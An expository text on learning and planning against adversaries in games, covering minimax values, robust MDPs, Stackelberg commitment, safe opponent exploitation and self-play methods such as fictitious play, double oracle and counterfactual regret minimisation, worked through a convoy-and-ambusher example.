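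While the agent is learning, its estimates for the two roads don't match any single ambusher strategy. A value of 3.5 for the north road would be correct if the ambusher waited there 65% of the time, but 1.8 for the south road would be correct if the ambusher waited on the north road 30% of the time. More generally, Garrido-Merchán argues that when an agent learns while its opponents learn, its value function averages over their changing behaviour and is not the value of any fixed game.

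Forgetting faster helps only partly. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the convoy would give up on the north road after 13 ambushes. But its estimates would keep fluctuating even against an ambusher that never changed its policy, which is why the convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires a shrinking learning rate. A fast learner may also end up in a cycle where the convoy moves south, the ambusher follows, the convoy moves back north, and so on. Garrido-Merchán warns that a flat learning curve can hide such a cycle, because average returns may stay level while both policies keep changing.

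The four payoffs in the table stayed fixed while the ambusher's habits changed, so a better remedy is to treat the two separately. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) does this in a model called a threatened MDP. The agent learns a value for each pair of actions, its own and the opponent's, and keeps a separate belief about what the opponent will do next. A convoy that knew the four payoffs and counted the ambusher's positions over the same 2,000 trips would still be ambushed many times before switching roads, but 1,734 times instead of 2,889, because each ambush in the north is also evidence that the south is clear.

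*Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026) tests a planning version of this method in the Coin Game, where two players on a 7 × 7 grid compete for two coins and 30% of moves go in the wrong direction. Across 1,000 trials of 40,000 episodes each, the planning agent earned more than an ordinary Q-learner that ignored its opponent, even when the agent had to learn the effects of its moves from experience. I doubt that the opponent model explains most of this gain, because a Q-learner with an opponent model learned more slowly than the ordinary one, since it had many more values to estimate. The method also assumes that the agent sees each of the opponent's actions afterwards and that the opponent's behaviour eventually settles down. Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge that an agent which relies on long-run counts adapts poorly to sudden changes late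 in training.

### Why the agent can't settle each state separately

In an MDP, the agent can pick the best action in each state separately once it knows the values of the next states, and it never needs to randomise. Garrido-Merchán traces nearly every difficulty of learning in games to losing one of these two properties.

A journey with two forks, each with the payoffs above, shows how states become linked. The ambusher studies the convoy's policy and then posts men in advance, with only enough to cover one road at one fork. If ambushed, the convoy loses only its earnings at that fork. The table gives the convoy's expected total when the ambusher chooses the most damaging position.

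| | Always north at fork 2 | Coin toss at fork 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always north at fork 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Coin toss at fork 1 | 8 | 11 |

If the convoy always goes north at fork 2, a coin toss at fork 1 lowers its total from 10 to 8, because it earns less at fork 1 and the ambusher waits at fork 2. If the convoy tosses a coin at fork 2, a coin toss at fork 1 raises its total from 8 to 11. The best rule at one fork depends on the rule at the other, because the ambusher looks at both rules before choosing a position. Against an ambusher that didn't respond, the convoy could have chosen its rule for each fork separately.

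The Bellman equation has a related problem. In an MDP, the agent has one number for each action in a state and takes the largest. In a game, the numbers also depend on the opponent's action, so they form a table in which the opponent chooses the column. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two players each choose 0 or 1. The agent's future is worth 9 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. The opponent gets 9 whenever the agent gets nothing. The largest number in the agent's table is 9, but the opponent can always choose 1 and leave the agent with nothing. An agent that recorded 9 as the value of this state would steer towards it from earlier states and get nothing every time.

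Shapley found a method for two-player zero-sum games in which both sides see the state. It still works one state at a time, but it solves a small game at each state instead of taking a maximum, and it relies on a worst-case objective instead of an expected return against a given opponent.

### Why the agent may need to randomise

If the convoy always takes the same road, an ambusher who knows this can wait there and reduce the convoy's earnings to 0. A more complicated schedule, such as alternating roads or following the digits of π, has the same weakness if the ambusher works it out. If the convoy instead chooses its road by tossing a coin before each trip, it earns an average of 3 when the ambusher waits in the north and 5 when the ambusher waits in the south. It therefore averages at least 3 even if the ambusher knows about the coin, and choosing between the roads with suitable unequal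 probabilities would guarantee a somewhat higher average.

The earlier proof that randomising never increases expected reward assumes fixed Q-values, so it still applies against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Against the ambusher with the 30% habit, for example, the coin toss has an expected reward of 4.4, while always going north has an expected reward of 7. Randomising helps when the opponent would otherwise exploit a predictable choice. Littman points out that players who take turns in full view of each other, as in backgammon, don't need to randomise, because neither has to guess the other's current move.

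Littman tested the consequences in a soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. Two players move at the same time, and a player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball. He trained one Q-learner against an opponent that moved at random and another against a second Q-learner. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it.

| How the policy trained | Wins against a random player | Wins against a hand-written player | Wins against its own challenger |
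|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

Both Q-learning policies looked almost perfect against the random player, but neither won a single game against its challenger. Ordinary Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Each challenger trained against a frozen opponent, so it faced an MDP and could find that defence by ordinary Q-learning. Littman also trained two policies with a worst-case objective. These could randomise, and they won 35.0% and 37.5% of games against their challengers. They would have won as often as they lost if training had fully converged. The two Q-learning policies also differed in their results against the hand-written player, which Littman attributes to luck because one happened to learn a defence that suited that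 opponent.

In his retrospective, Littman says critics of this test asked why the agent should stop learning before it meets its challenger, since an agent that keeps adapting could correct a predictable habit before the opponent exploits it, and might not need to randomise at all. Littman accepts that continual learning is sometimes useful but thinks it is also reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to beat. The objection also assumes that the agent adapts faster than its opponent. If the agent's learning rule is deterministic, an opponent who knows the rule and has seen the same events can calculate the next action and prepare for it.

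### What hidden information adds

When players move simultaneously, only the other player's current choice is hidden from each of them. In many contests, each side also has lasting private knowledge, such as its cards or the position of its troops. A side's actions can reveal what it knows, so they can help or hurt it beyond their immediate effects.

Suppose the convoy recruits an informer who reports each morning where the ambusher is waiting. Against the ambusher with the 30% habit, average earnings rise from 7 to 8.8, because the convoy now takes the south road whenever the north is dangerous. But an ambusher who never meets the convoy may suspect a leak and look for the informer. If the convoy deliberately drives into one ambush in the north, it gives up the 6 it could have earned in the south. Since the informer adds 1.8 per trip, the convoy recovers this loss if the sacrifice protects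 the informer for four more trips. If the danger were landslides, the convoy would have no reason to ignore a warning, since landslides do not respond to what it does.

Bluffing has a similar explanation. Garrido-Merchán solves Kuhn poker, a two-player game with one jack, one queen and one king. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card. The first player may bet another chip, and the second must then fold or call. If the first player bet only with the king, a second player holding the queen would fold to every bet, and the king would never win more than the one chip the second player had already put in.

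Occasionally betting with the jack changes this. With the queen, folding costs the second player one chip, while calling wins two chips from a jack and loses two to a king. Folding and calling are equally good when one bet in four comes from a jack, since 2 × ¼ − 2 × ¾ = −1. The first player produces this ratio by betting with the jack one-third as often as with the king. If the first player bluffed less often, the second player could always fold the queen, and if the first player bluffed more often, the second player could always call. A program can therefore learn to bluff just by maximising its expected winnings against an opponent who draws conclusions from its bets.

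Hidden information also makes beliefs harder to work with. In the earlier example of an object in one of two rooms, the probability that the object was in each room summarised everything useful in the sensor readings. But an opponent's next move depends on what the opponent has seen, so the agent needs a belief about that too. The opponent may in turn have beliefs about what the agent has seen and believes, so the agent needs beliefs about those, and so on without end. Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary is enough.

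A convoy that expects the ambusher to wait in the south out of habit goes north. An ambusher who anticipates this waits in the north, and a convoy that anticipates that move goes south. Gallego and colleagues stop this reasoning at a chosen depth, but at any depth the convoy's choice depends on a guess about how far ahead the ambusher has reasoned.

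## What can an agent maximise when the opponent is unknown or hostile?

The expected return J(π₁, π₂) depends on the opponent's policy π₂, which the agent does not choose and may not know. Objectives for contests differ mainly in what they substitute for π₂: the opponent's most damaging policy, an average over likely policies, or the opponent's best response to the agent's policy.

### The minimax value

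A cautious convoy can judge each policy by its worst average result. If it goes north with probability x, it earns 6(1 − x) on average when the ambusher waits in the north and 10x when the ambusher waits in the south. As x rises, the first amount falls and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at x = 0.375. The convoy then earns 3.75 on average wherever the ambusher waits, while a coin toss guarantees an average of only 3.

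This number is the game's minimax value:

v = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂)

The convoy takes the road with the higher reward less often because the ambusher has more reason to guard it. If the ambusher waits in the north with probability 0.625, the convoy's expected reward is 3.75 on either road. The most the convoy can guarantee itself is therefore 3.75, which is also the least the ambusher can hold it to. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two values are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game if both players can randomise.

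In a two-player zero-sum game, policies that guarantee each player the minimax value form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own policy. The converse also holds: every equilibrium policy guarantees its player the minimax value. All equilibria therefore have the same value, and it does not matter which one the opponent is playing.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. For the convoy, it is 3.75 minus the policy's worst-case earnings, or 0.75 for the coin toss and 3.75 for always going north. Rudolph and colleagues define it for a pair of policies:

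expl(π₁, π₂) = [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

The first term is what a best-responding convoy earns against the given ambusher, and the second is what the given convoy earns against a best-responding ambusher. For the coin-tossing convoy and the ambusher with the 30% habit, the result is (7 − 3)/2 = 2. Dividing by two gives the average winnings of a best-responding opponent who plays each side half the time. The result is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

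Shapley extended the minimax value to games with many states by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation:

V∗(s) = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of E[ r₁ + γ V∗(s′) ]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the players' probabilities for their actions in state s. Suppose an ambush now destroys the convoy, while a successful trip allows another, and γ is 0.9. If V is the value of having a convoy, a successful trip is worth 10 + 0.9V in the north and 6 + 0.9V in the south. Starting from V = 0, solving the game gives a value of 3.75. Putting each new value back into the table gives 5.51, then 6.33, and eventually converges to 7.02. The convoy now goes north 43% of the time, because the prospect of further trips adds the same amount to a successful trip on either road, which makes the two payoffs proportionally closer.

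The iteration converges for the same reason as ordinary value iteration. If no entry in a payoff table changes by more than d, the value of the game changes by at most d, so discounting shrinks the error in each round.

Large games can rarely be calculated in full, and a guarantee can fail in states that training did not reach. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) studies games in which only one player can act in each state, so neither needs to randomise. Its Q-learning rule adds the value of the next state if the same player moves again and subtracts it if the opponent does. With one player, learning can stop early and still give an accurate estimate of the final policy's return, provided that the policy stays within explored states. An opponent can steer the game into unexplored states, where the estimates are unreliable.

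Anderson and colleagues tested this in Atlatl, a wargame on a hexagonal grid, using a scenario with about a billion states. After ordinary training, the red side earned less reward than its Q-values predicted against some of 16 hand-written opponents. They then included those opponents in training and stopped only when the set of visited states and the Q-values no longer changed, after about 500,000 games. Red then earned at least as much as its Q-values predicted against all 16. There is no guarantee that it would do so against an opponent not included in training, and the policies trained this way tended to be more conservative.

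### Robust MDPs

Engineers face a similar problem when they do not know an environment's transition probabilities exactly. A robust MDP gives a set 𝒫(s, a) of permitted transition probabilities for each state and action, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set:

V(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

In Garrido-Merchán's example, an agent chooses between two actions that lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. Action a reaches the better state with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and action b reaches it with probability 0.7. An agent that uses the midpoint, 0.75, expects 7.5 from a and 7 from b, so it chooses a. A robust agent assumes the lowest probability, 0.6, so it values a at 6 and chooses b. More data on the average outcome of a would not resolve this difference, because the robust agent values a by its worst case.

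This is a zero-sum game between the agent and nature. The agent picks an action, then nature sees it and picks the transition probabilities. If the permitted sets of probabilities are closed and convex, and nature can choose from each set independently of the others, the robust equation above is Shapley's equation for this game. The agent does not need to randomise, because nature sees the chosen action before moving.

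The convoy's 3.75 depends on the ambusher having to choose a road before seeing which one the convoy has taken. If the ambusher could see this and still get there first, both roads would be worth 0. The corresponding assumption in a robust MDP is that nature chooses the probabilities for all actions in a state before it sees the agent's action. Under that assumption, the best robust policy may be random.

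Nature can also be too strong if it chooses independently in every state. In the journey with two forks, the ambusher had enough men for one road at one fork. If the convoy goes north with probability 0.375 at each fork, it is guaranteed an average of 11.25, with 7.5 from the unguarded fork and 3.75 from the guarded one. Treating the forks separately in a robust MDP would allow an ambush at both and reduce the guarantee to 7.5.

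Robust adversarial training, which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the written-down set with a second learner. This adversary disturbs the agent, for example by pushing a simulated robot, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Garrido-Merchán notes that the agent has no reason to randomise if the adversary's network receives the agent's current action as an input, but may need to otherwise. The method requires no list of probabilities, but it prepares the agent only for disturbances that the adversary can produce and has learned to use.

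### Beliefs about the opponent

A convoy that knows something about local ambushers may not want to assume the worst. It can list the likely types of opponent, give each a prior probability p(k), and maximise its average return:

max over π₁ of Σ p(k) J(π₁, π₂ᵏ), with the sum over types k

Suppose half of all ambushers wait in the north 30% of the time and the other half wait there 90% of the time. On the first trip, the chance of an ambusher in the north is 0.6, so the north road is worth 4 and the south road 3.6, and the convoy goes north. If it then learns that the ambusher was in the north, the probability that the ambusher is the 90% type rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of an ambusher in the north next time rises to 0.75. The south road is now worth 4.5 and the north road 2.5, so the convoy switches.

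If each type follows a fixed rule, the agent can treat its belief about the type as part of the state, as in the sensor example. The resulting policy has the highest average return under the prior, but it may do poorly against a particular type. On the first trip, for example, the convoy earns an average of only 1 if the ambusher is of the second type. If the convoy gives a type a prior probability of zero, no observation can raise it.

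Gallego and colleagues prefer beliefs to equilibrium calculations in security problems because game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, and attackers try to conceal theirs. In their threatened MDPs, the agent weights its values by its belief about the opponent's next action b,

Q(s, a) = Σ p(b | s) Q(s, a, b),

and chooses the action with the largest result. A level-1 agent estimates p(b | s) from how often the opponent has taken each action. A level-2 agent assumes that the opponent is a level-1 agent and simulates its learning.

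The agent's depth of reasoning made a large difference in the experiments. In one repeated game, an opponent hid a prize in whichever of two boxes the agent had recently chosen less often, and a penalty in the other. The opponent exploited an ordinary Q-learner. A level-1 agent that gave more weight to recent observations broke even, and a level-2 agent made a profit, even though the opponent was not exactly the learner it had assumed. In the game of chicken, where the worst outcome occurs when neither player gives way, an established multi-agent learning algorithm exploited the level-1 agent but lost to the level-2 agent.

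These results show how much reward an agent can gain from a good model of its opponent, and that an opponent can exploit an agent whose model is one level too shallow. To avoid fixing the level in advance, Gallego and colleagues also let the agent keep several models and raise the weight of those that predict the opponent's actions correctly. In their experiments, the weights did not change when the opponent took an action that no model had predicted, so the agent learned nothing from the evidence that its list of models was incomplete.

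### Moving first

Sometimes the opponent can observe the agent's policy before acting, as when a defender builds fortifications and an attacker inspects them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a policy, the follower plays a best response BR(π₁), and the leader maximises

J₁(π₁, BR(π₁)).

In zero-sum games, a leader with a minimax policy loses nothing by revealing it. The convoy can publish its probability of 0.375 and still earn 3.75, as long as it keeps each day's road secret. When the two sides' interests are not directly opposed, moving first can be an advantage. Garrido-Merchán gives this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

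| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays A, which gives it a higher payoff than B whatever the follower does. The follower responds with X, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing A slightly less than half the time, the follower prefers Y, and the leader gets almost 3.5. At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent, but by convention it chooses what suits the leader, who then gets 3.5. Garrido-Merchán claims that a leader who cannot randomise gets none of this gain, but committing to B every time already raises the leader's payoff to 3. Either commitment works only if the follower believes that the leader will not switch back to A at the last moment.

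In *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model*, a 2025 paper from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Wong applied this objective to network defence. Each node in the network produces value that reaches the defender only along a connected path. The defender reinforces a limited number of nodes, and the attacker sees which ones and disables others. The defender's payoff is the value that still arrives, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that value.

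Wong trained the two sides alternately. The attacker learned to respond to defences that an initial defender produced, the defender then learned against this attacker, and so on until neither side's choices changed. A frozen attacker is less of a problem here than it was for the convoy, because the attacker's policy takes the defence as an input and can still respond to a new one, though it responds well only to defences similar to those it has trained on. In a network of 30 nodes, the defender learned to protect three nodes whose loss would have cut every path, but the attacker still disabled a large part of the network. Training did not reliably reach an equilibrium, and the outcome depended on the initial training parameters.

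A defender loses more when the attacker can see its deployments. Suppose the defender has one guard for two depots, worth 10 and 6. If the attacker can see the guard, the defender protects the larger depot and loses 6. If the guard's position is secret, the defender can protect the larger depot with probability 0.625 and lose 3.75 on average. The Stackelberg objective therefore suits defences that are impossible to hide, such as walls, better than patrols that can vary their routes.

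### What caution costs

Worst-case planning forgoes gains against weak opponents. The table shows what the convoy earns on average under four policies.

| Convoy's policy | Ambusher in the north 30% of the time | Ambusher in the north 62.5% of the time (equilibrium) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 7 | 3.75 | 0 |
| North half the time | 4.4 | 3.75 | 3 |
| North 37.5% of the time (minimax) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
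| Always south | 1.8 | 3.75 | 0 |

Against the ambusher with the 30% habit, the minimax policy earns 3.25 less per trip than always going north. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same dilemma in general terms. Equilibrium play is too conservative against opponents of limited ability, while a best response to an estimated model of the opponent has no safety guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

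One reply is that weak opponents often lose to a minimax policy anyway. If the ambusher stays at home, the minimax convoy earns 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 6 = 7.5, twice its guarantee, without looking for any weakness. Complex games give opponents many chances to blunder like this, and Rudolph and colleagues write that even a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to win reliably in practice. The reply is weaker for games like the original convoy problem, where the minimax policy earns the same whatever the opponent does.

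The guarantee also covers only the responses that the modeller thought possible. If the ambusher has enough men for both roads, the convoy's guaranteed 3.75 becomes 0. In the robust MDP example, raising the lower limit for action a from 0.6 to 0.71 would reverse the robust agent's choice. Including more possibilities makes the guarantee more reliable but lowers its value, and if the modeller includes enough of them, no action looks acceptable.

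Defenders of worst-case planning can answer that other methods need such a list too. An agent with a prior needs a list of opponent types and a probability for each, whereas a minimax agent needs to know only what the opponent can do. The rules of a board game specify this completely. In a security problem or a war, the opponent's options are often the main uncertainty, so the objection is much stronger there.

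### Exploiting weak opponents at limited risk

Several methods aim for a point between the two extremes. The simplest sets a limit ε on how far the guarantee may fall below the minimax value and then does as well as possible against a model π̂₂ of the opponent:

maximise J(π₁, π̂₂), subject to min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) ≥ v − ε

If the convoy models its opponent as having the 30% habit and ε is 0.75, the solution is to go north half the time. The convoy then earns 4.4 if the model is right and at least 3 if it is wrong. Compared with the 3.75 it could guarantee, it gains 0.65 in the first case and loses at most 0.75 in the second.

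The constraint is hard to handle in large games. A more practical method, the restricted Nash response, solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do its worst:

max over π₁ of { p J(π₁, π̂₂) + (1 − p) min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) }

At p = 0 the result is a minimax policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), varying p gives the best available combinations of gain and exploitability. The convoy game is too small to show this well, because the convoy plays its minimax policy below p ≈ 0.54 and always goes north above it.

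Larger games allow a better trade-off between gain and exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, against an opponent that made small errors in many situations. With p = 0.5, the agent captured 46% of the gain from a full best response but was only 6% as exploitable. In the convoy game, a policy that captures 20% of the gain is also 20% as exploitable.

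Safe opponent exploitation is a stricter standard, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) define in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* as trying to exploit an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm found a way to do this in repeated games. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* summarises it, the agent tracks what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that amount.

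If the ambusher stays at home one day, for example, the minimax convoy earns an average of 7.5 on that trip, which is 3.75 more than its guarantee. It can then go north with certainty on one later trip and still expect a total of at least 7.5 over the two trips, twice the value of the game, because the worst possible average on the later trip is 0. An ambusher who always waits on one of the two roads never provides such a surplus, however predictable he is, because the minimax convoy earns an average of exactly 3.75 wherever he waits. The convoy therefore can't exploit the 30% habit without risking some of its guarantee.

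*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) compares an unrestricted learner with a cautious algorithm of this general kind, which used only actions that a minimax policy would sometimes take. Against opponents close to equilibrium, the unrestricted learner lost money while the cautious algorithm made a profit. Against a very weak opponent, the unrestricted learner began to profit much sooner and eventually overtook the cautious one.

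Li and Huang's agent instead checks each policy before using it. It starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions. It treats an action's frequency as a weakness only when the whole confidence interval lies well away from the equilibrium frequency, and then it assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data. It computes restricted Nash responses to the resulting model for several values of p, and rejects any response that would lose more than a fixed budget per hand, on average, to a perfect opponent. An error in the model can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot raise its expected loss per hand above the budget, even if the opponent knows the policy.

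Against 24 scripted Leduc opponents, this agent eventually gained 6.2 times as much per hand as a method that waited for strong evidence and then switched fully to exploitation. A third method used the same opponent model but chose randomly between equilibrium play and a best response before each hand. Its exploitability was 2.04, compared with 0.15 for the checked policies, because a perfect opponent could punish the hands on which it played the best response. The checks require a game small enough to calculate the opponent's best response exactly. In a larger version of Leduc, the agent often had too few observations in short matches to confirm any weakness. Because the budget applies to every hand, a strong opponent could in principle win that amount repeatedly, which Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would not allow.

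*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play directly. In two small poker games, it earned more than a baseline agent against every weak opponent tested. In Leduc, it also nearly broke even against an equilibrium player. The second result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because an equilibrium player does not try to exploit anyone, and only an opponent that searches for weaknesses can reveal how exploitable a policy is. In the table above, all four convoy policies earn 3.75 against the equilibrium ambusher, including the two that guarantee nothing.

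In full-scale poker, the exact equilibrium is unknown, so no agent can guarantee itself the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini replace that value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's own approximate strategy, which still gives a definite lower bound. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that strategies for large games are exploitable anyway, and similarly requires only that adapting to an opponent not make a strategy more exploitable. These standards are easier to meet, but they protect the agent only as well as its original strategy did.

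### Shared interests and third parties

The minimax guarantee is useful in two-player zero-sum games because the opponent's best outcome is the agent's worst, so an opponent acting in its own interest also tries to do the agent the most harm. In a general-sum game, doing the most harm may hurt the opponent too, so an agent that plans for it may be preparing for something the opponent doesn't want to do.

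Suppose two allied patrols must meet at a north or a south bridge without communicating. If both go north, the first patrol earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both go south, the payoffs are reversed. If they miss each other, both earn nothing. Garrido-Merchán analyses a game with these payoffs and finds three Nash equilibria. The patrols can both go north, both go south, or randomise so that each earns ⅔ on average and they miss each other five times in nine.

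The first patrol can guarantee itself ⅔ by going north one-third of the time, but this is less than it would earn at either bridge if both patrols went there. Always going north is part of an equilibrium but guarantees nothing, because the second patrol may be following the equilibrium in which both go south. In the zero-sum convoy game, by contrast, the convoy's equilibrium policy earned at least 3.75 whatever the ambusher did.

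Shapley's method has no straightforward counterpart here either. A learning rule that solved a small game at each state would have to choose among equilibria with different payoffs, and its updates might not converge. Garrido-Merchán also reports a 2005 proof by Zinkevich and colleagues that two general-sum games can have identical Q-values but different equilibria. So no rule that derives a stationary equilibrium policy from Q-values alone can be right for both games.

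With three or more players, the guarantee can fail even when the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. All three tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium in which each player breaks even on average. But if the other two always match each other, a player who tosses a coin is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. The two can match without any agreement, for example if both always choose heads. If they coordinate through a secret shared coin toss, the third player has no policy that avoids the loss.

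*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise that also covers these games. The agent assumes that each opponent plays a best response with probability 1 − ε and the strategy most damaging to the agent with probability ε. If the agent has a model of an opponent, it can use the model in place of the damaging strategy, which extends the restricted Nash response to general-sum and many-player games. The agent must choose ε for each opponent, so its policy again depends on how hostile it judges them to be.

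## How do agents train against opponents that are also learning?

To learn a strategy that guarantees the minimax value, an agent must play opponents that exploit its weaknesses. Nobody can write such opponents by hand for a large game, so developers usually rely on self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself and its opponents improve as it does. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. In games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, the simplest form of self-play can run indefinitely without approaching an equilibrium.

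### Why plain self-play can go in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by repeatedly switching to the best response to its own previous policy. If it starts with rock, it switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each policy beats the previous one in every round, but an opponent who knows the agent's current policy can also beat it in every round. Only the agent's average play over time approaches the equilibrium, because it plays each action one-third of the time over a full cycle.

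Learning in small steps doesn't prevent this. In the convoy game, the equilibrium has the convoy going north with probability 0.375 and the ambusher waiting there with probability 0.625. Let u and w be the amounts by which the two players' current probabilities exceed these values. The convoy's expected reward is then 3.75 − 16uw. If both players take a gradient step at the same time, the convoy to raise this number and the ambusher to lower it, the result is

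u ← u − cw and w ← w + cu,

where c is 16 times the step size. Squaring the two new values and adding them gives (1 + c²)(u² + w²). The policies therefore circle the equilibrium and end each step slightly further from it. At c = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or 64% in 100 steps, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

The average reward doesn't show how far the agents are from equilibrium. The product uw is positive for half of each circle and negative for the other half, so the convoy's average reward stays close to 3.75. Garrido-Merchán calculated an example in which the distance from equilibrium grew from 0.036 to 1.202 over 2,000 steps while the return stayed at zero. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent playing an exact copy of itself always breaks even on average, so its self-play return doesn't measure how well it plays.

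### An impossibility result

In 2003, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no learning rule in a large class converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. Each rule in the class is fixed and deterministic, and adjusts a player's policy smoothly and continuously. It can use the player's own payoffs and everyone's current policies, but not earlier play or the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell call rules that ignore the other players' payoffs "uncoupled". Their counterexamples have three players with two actions each.

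The theorem allows for rules that use memory or randomness, and for rules that converge in a narrower class of games. The training methods below are of the second kind, since their guarantees cover two-player zero-sum games. Most of them also guarantee convergence only for an average over time.

### Fictitious play

Averaging a cycle of best responses is not enough by itself. If the convoy and the ambusher take turns responding to each other's latest choice, the convoy uses each road half the time, which guarantees it only 3 per trip instead of 3.75. Averaging worked for rock-paper-scissors because the game's three actions are symmetric.

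George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The table shows the convoy example when both players start in the north and then update at the same time.

| Rounds | Convoy's average share of trips north | Reward this average policy guarantees |
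|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 0.29 | 2.9 |

The convoy overshoots in both directions, and its guarantee can fall for several rounds before rising again. In every round, its newest policy is still to take a single road, which guarantees nothing.

In a game with many moves, an agent can play the average of its earlier policies by picking one at random before the game and following it to the end. But storing every earlier policy is impractical when there are thousands of large networks. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a 2016 method, instead trains one network by reinforcement learning to find best responses and a second to imitate the average of those responses.

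### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Double oracle keeps a list of policies for each player. Choosing policies from these lists is treated as a small game, called the metagame. The algorithm solves the metagame exactly, computes each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds these responses to the lists, and repeats until neither player can improve.

Suppose both lists in the convoy game start with only "north". The convoy's best response is south, so it adds south to its list. The ambusher's best response is north, which is already on its list. In the enlarged metagame the convoy always goes south, so the ambusher adds south as well. Both lists are now complete, and solving the next metagame gives the equilibrium probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625. Double oracle reaches these numbers after two additions, whereas fictitious play only approaches them.

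Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same procedure to large games by training each new policy with reinforcement learning. The opponents on the list are frozen, so each training run is an ordinary single-agent problem. But Rudolph and colleagues point out that fictitious play and double oracle both need a new best response in every round, which in a large game means solving an entire reinforcement-learning problem each time. Either method may need a great many rounds.

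### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single action every time. Suppose the ambusher waited in the north on six of ten trips and the convoy earned 30 in total. Always going north would have earned 40 and always going south 36, so the convoy's regret is 10, or 1 per trip. A simple learning rule called regret matching chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much more the learner would have earned by always taking that action. That is 10 for north and 6 for south, so the convoy next goes north with probability 10/16. Under this rule, the regret per trip shrinks towards zero whatever the ambusher does.

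If both players keep their regret low, their average policies are close to an equilibrium. Let J̄ be the convoy's average reward and let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the players' average policies. The two regrets per trip are

R₁ = max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π̄₂) − J̄

R₂ = J̄ − min over π₂′ of J(π̄₁, π₂′).

When we add them, J̄ cancels, and the sum is the numerator in the definition of exploitability. So the exploitability of the two average policies is exactly (R₁ + R₂)/2.

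Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), from 2007, extends this to games with many decisions. It runs a separate regret minimiser at each information state, which is everything a player knows when making a decision, such as its own cards and the bets so far. It weights the results there by the probability, given chance and the opponent's strategy, that the game would reach that state if the player tried to get there. With these weights, low regret at every information state implies low regret in the whole game. CFR usually converges faster than fictitious play or double oracle, and variants of it were central to the programs that beat poker professionals in 2017.

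CFR is hard to combine with neural networks that learn from sampled games. The simplest version divides each result by the probability of the sampled moves, to correct for the games it did not sample. After 20 decisions with two equally likely options each, this multiplies the result by about a million. Networks have difficulty learning from such noisy targets. A later method, ESCHER, avoids the division by learning the values of positions, but Rudolph and colleagues note that it has to collect data with a uniform policy, which may rarely reach the positions that matter.

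### Regularised methods

Regularisation adds a pull towards a reference policy to the objective, so that the current policy converges without averaging over old ones. In the convoy calculation, suppose each step also moves both players a fraction k of the way towards the reference. Each step then multiplies their squared distance from the point where they settle by (1 − k)² + c². With c = 0.1, a pull of just 1% makes this factor 0.9901, so the players spiral inward instead of outward.

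The reference keeps the players from settling exactly at the equilibrium. If the reference is a coin toss for both players, the convoy ends up going north 38.9% of the time, compared with 37.5% at equilibrium. If the players then adopt the policies they have reached as the new reference and start again, the convoy settles at 37.4%.

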